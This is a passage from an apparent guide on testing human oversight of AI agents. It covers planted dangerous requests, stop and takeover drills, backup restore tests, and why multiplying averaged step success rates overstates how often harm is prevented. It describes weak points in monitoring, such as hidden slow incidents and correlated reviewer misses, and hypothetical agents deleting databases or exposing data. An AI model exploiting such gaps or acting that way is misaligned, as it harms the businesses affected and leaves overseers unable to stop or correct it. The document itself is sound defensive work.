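A company's planted requests should include the mistakes it fears most, not just obvious ones such as a command to erase a whole disk. For the disk run, a good test would be a request to delete a harmless-looking directory that the backup software still uses. The company should also pair each dangerous request with a similar harmless one to measure how often the reviewer refuses needlessly.

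Planting dangerous requests also changes how reviewers behave. If one real command in 10,000 is dangerous and the company adds two dangerous ones to every 100 requests, dangerous commands become about 200 times as common. People miss fewer targets when targets are less rare, so the measured catch rate is valid only while the planting continues. This is a good reason to continue it, as airports do. Managers should use the results mainly to improve prompts and workloads. Punishing reviewers for each miss would create the problem the test could have revealed, a moral crumple zone in which reviewers are blamed for failures they had little control over.

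### Drills for stopping, taking over and restoring

A *stop drill* measures how long an agent keeps acting after something goes wrong. A company could run a harmless agent that adds a numbered line to a test file every 20 seconds, with a subagent and a queued job doing the same. At an unannounced time, the monitoring software reports that the agent is misbehaving, and the on-call engineer has to stop it.

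The file shows exactly how many actions the agent took after the alert. If the alert went out at line 100 and the last line is 124, the agent took 24 more actions, or eight minutes' worth. If new lines appear an hour later, the engineer missed the queued job. Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, with whoever is on call.

An average can hide dangerous delays. Suppose harm becomes permanent after 12 minutes, and ten drills take 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 14 and 41 minutes. The engineer is too late in two drills, even though the average is 10.6 minutes.

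A *timed takeover* starts where the stop drill ends. On a copy of the production system, the company stops an agent halfway through a realistic task, such as moving customers to a new database. An engineer then has to finish the task or restore the system to its earlier state without the agent's help. The clock should stop only when an independent check shows that the system works, because people often respond long before they regain control.

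In a *restore test*, staff recover the system from its backups and measure how long this takes and how much recent data is missing. Suppose the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 4 p.m. If the restore takes three hours and checking it takes one, the service returns at 8 p.m. without the orders from the 14 hours before the deletion. If the company can accept a four-hour outage but not the missing orders, it needs more frequent backups.

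The same exercise can test the audit log. A colleague who didn't take part should be able to find the action that caused the loss, the account used and any approval. IAPP notes that many companies have rules for keeping logs but can't prove that the rules cover the relevant AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records.

### Multiplying the chances

Each of these tests covers only part of the response. To prevent harm, a person has to receive an alert, recognise the problem and act in time:

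*chance of preventing harm = chance of being alerted × chance of recognising the problem once alerted × chance of acting in time once it is recognised*

Suppose a company stages 100 incidents in which an agent opens a test database to the internet. An alert reaches the engineer in 90. The engineer recognises the problem in 54 of those, or 60 per cent, and closes the database before the deadline in 43 of the 54, or about 80 per cent. The overall chance is:

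*0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 43%*

All three figures are above half, but the person fails more often than not. The company can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Perfect alerts would raise the success rate only to 48 per cent. If clearer alerts raised recognition from 60 to 90 per cent, the success rate would reach about 65 per cent.

The formula is correct because each step's chance of success is calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded. A company that measures the steps in separate tests and multiplies the averages can get a badly wrong result, because that method works only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another.

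Suppose half of all incidents are obvious but fast, such as a deleted volume, and half are slow but hidden, such as prices that an agent has rounded incorrectly:

| | Alerted | Recognised | In time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and obvious | 100% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Slow and hidden | 20% | 30% | 100% | 6% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** | **55%** | **7.5%** |

Multiplying the three averages gives almost 20 per cent, but the person prevents harm in only 7.5 per cent of incidents. The product is too high because one kind of incident has good alerts and the other has ample time, but no incident has both.

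Backup reviewers also help less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the first reviewer. If two engineers each miss 40 per cent of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 per cent get past both. The figure stays at 40 per cent if they always miss the same requests. An outage can also disable several safeguards at once, as happened at AWS in October 2025 when a fault damaged the tools its engineers needed to fix it.

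A company can avoid these errors by staging whole incidents, from the agent's first harmful action to the repaired system, and counting how often people prevent the harm. It should report the results separately for fast and slow incidents, and for day and night shifts. These exercises take a lot of staff time, so most companies will manage only a few each year and will still need the quicker tests of single steps to find out which step is failing.
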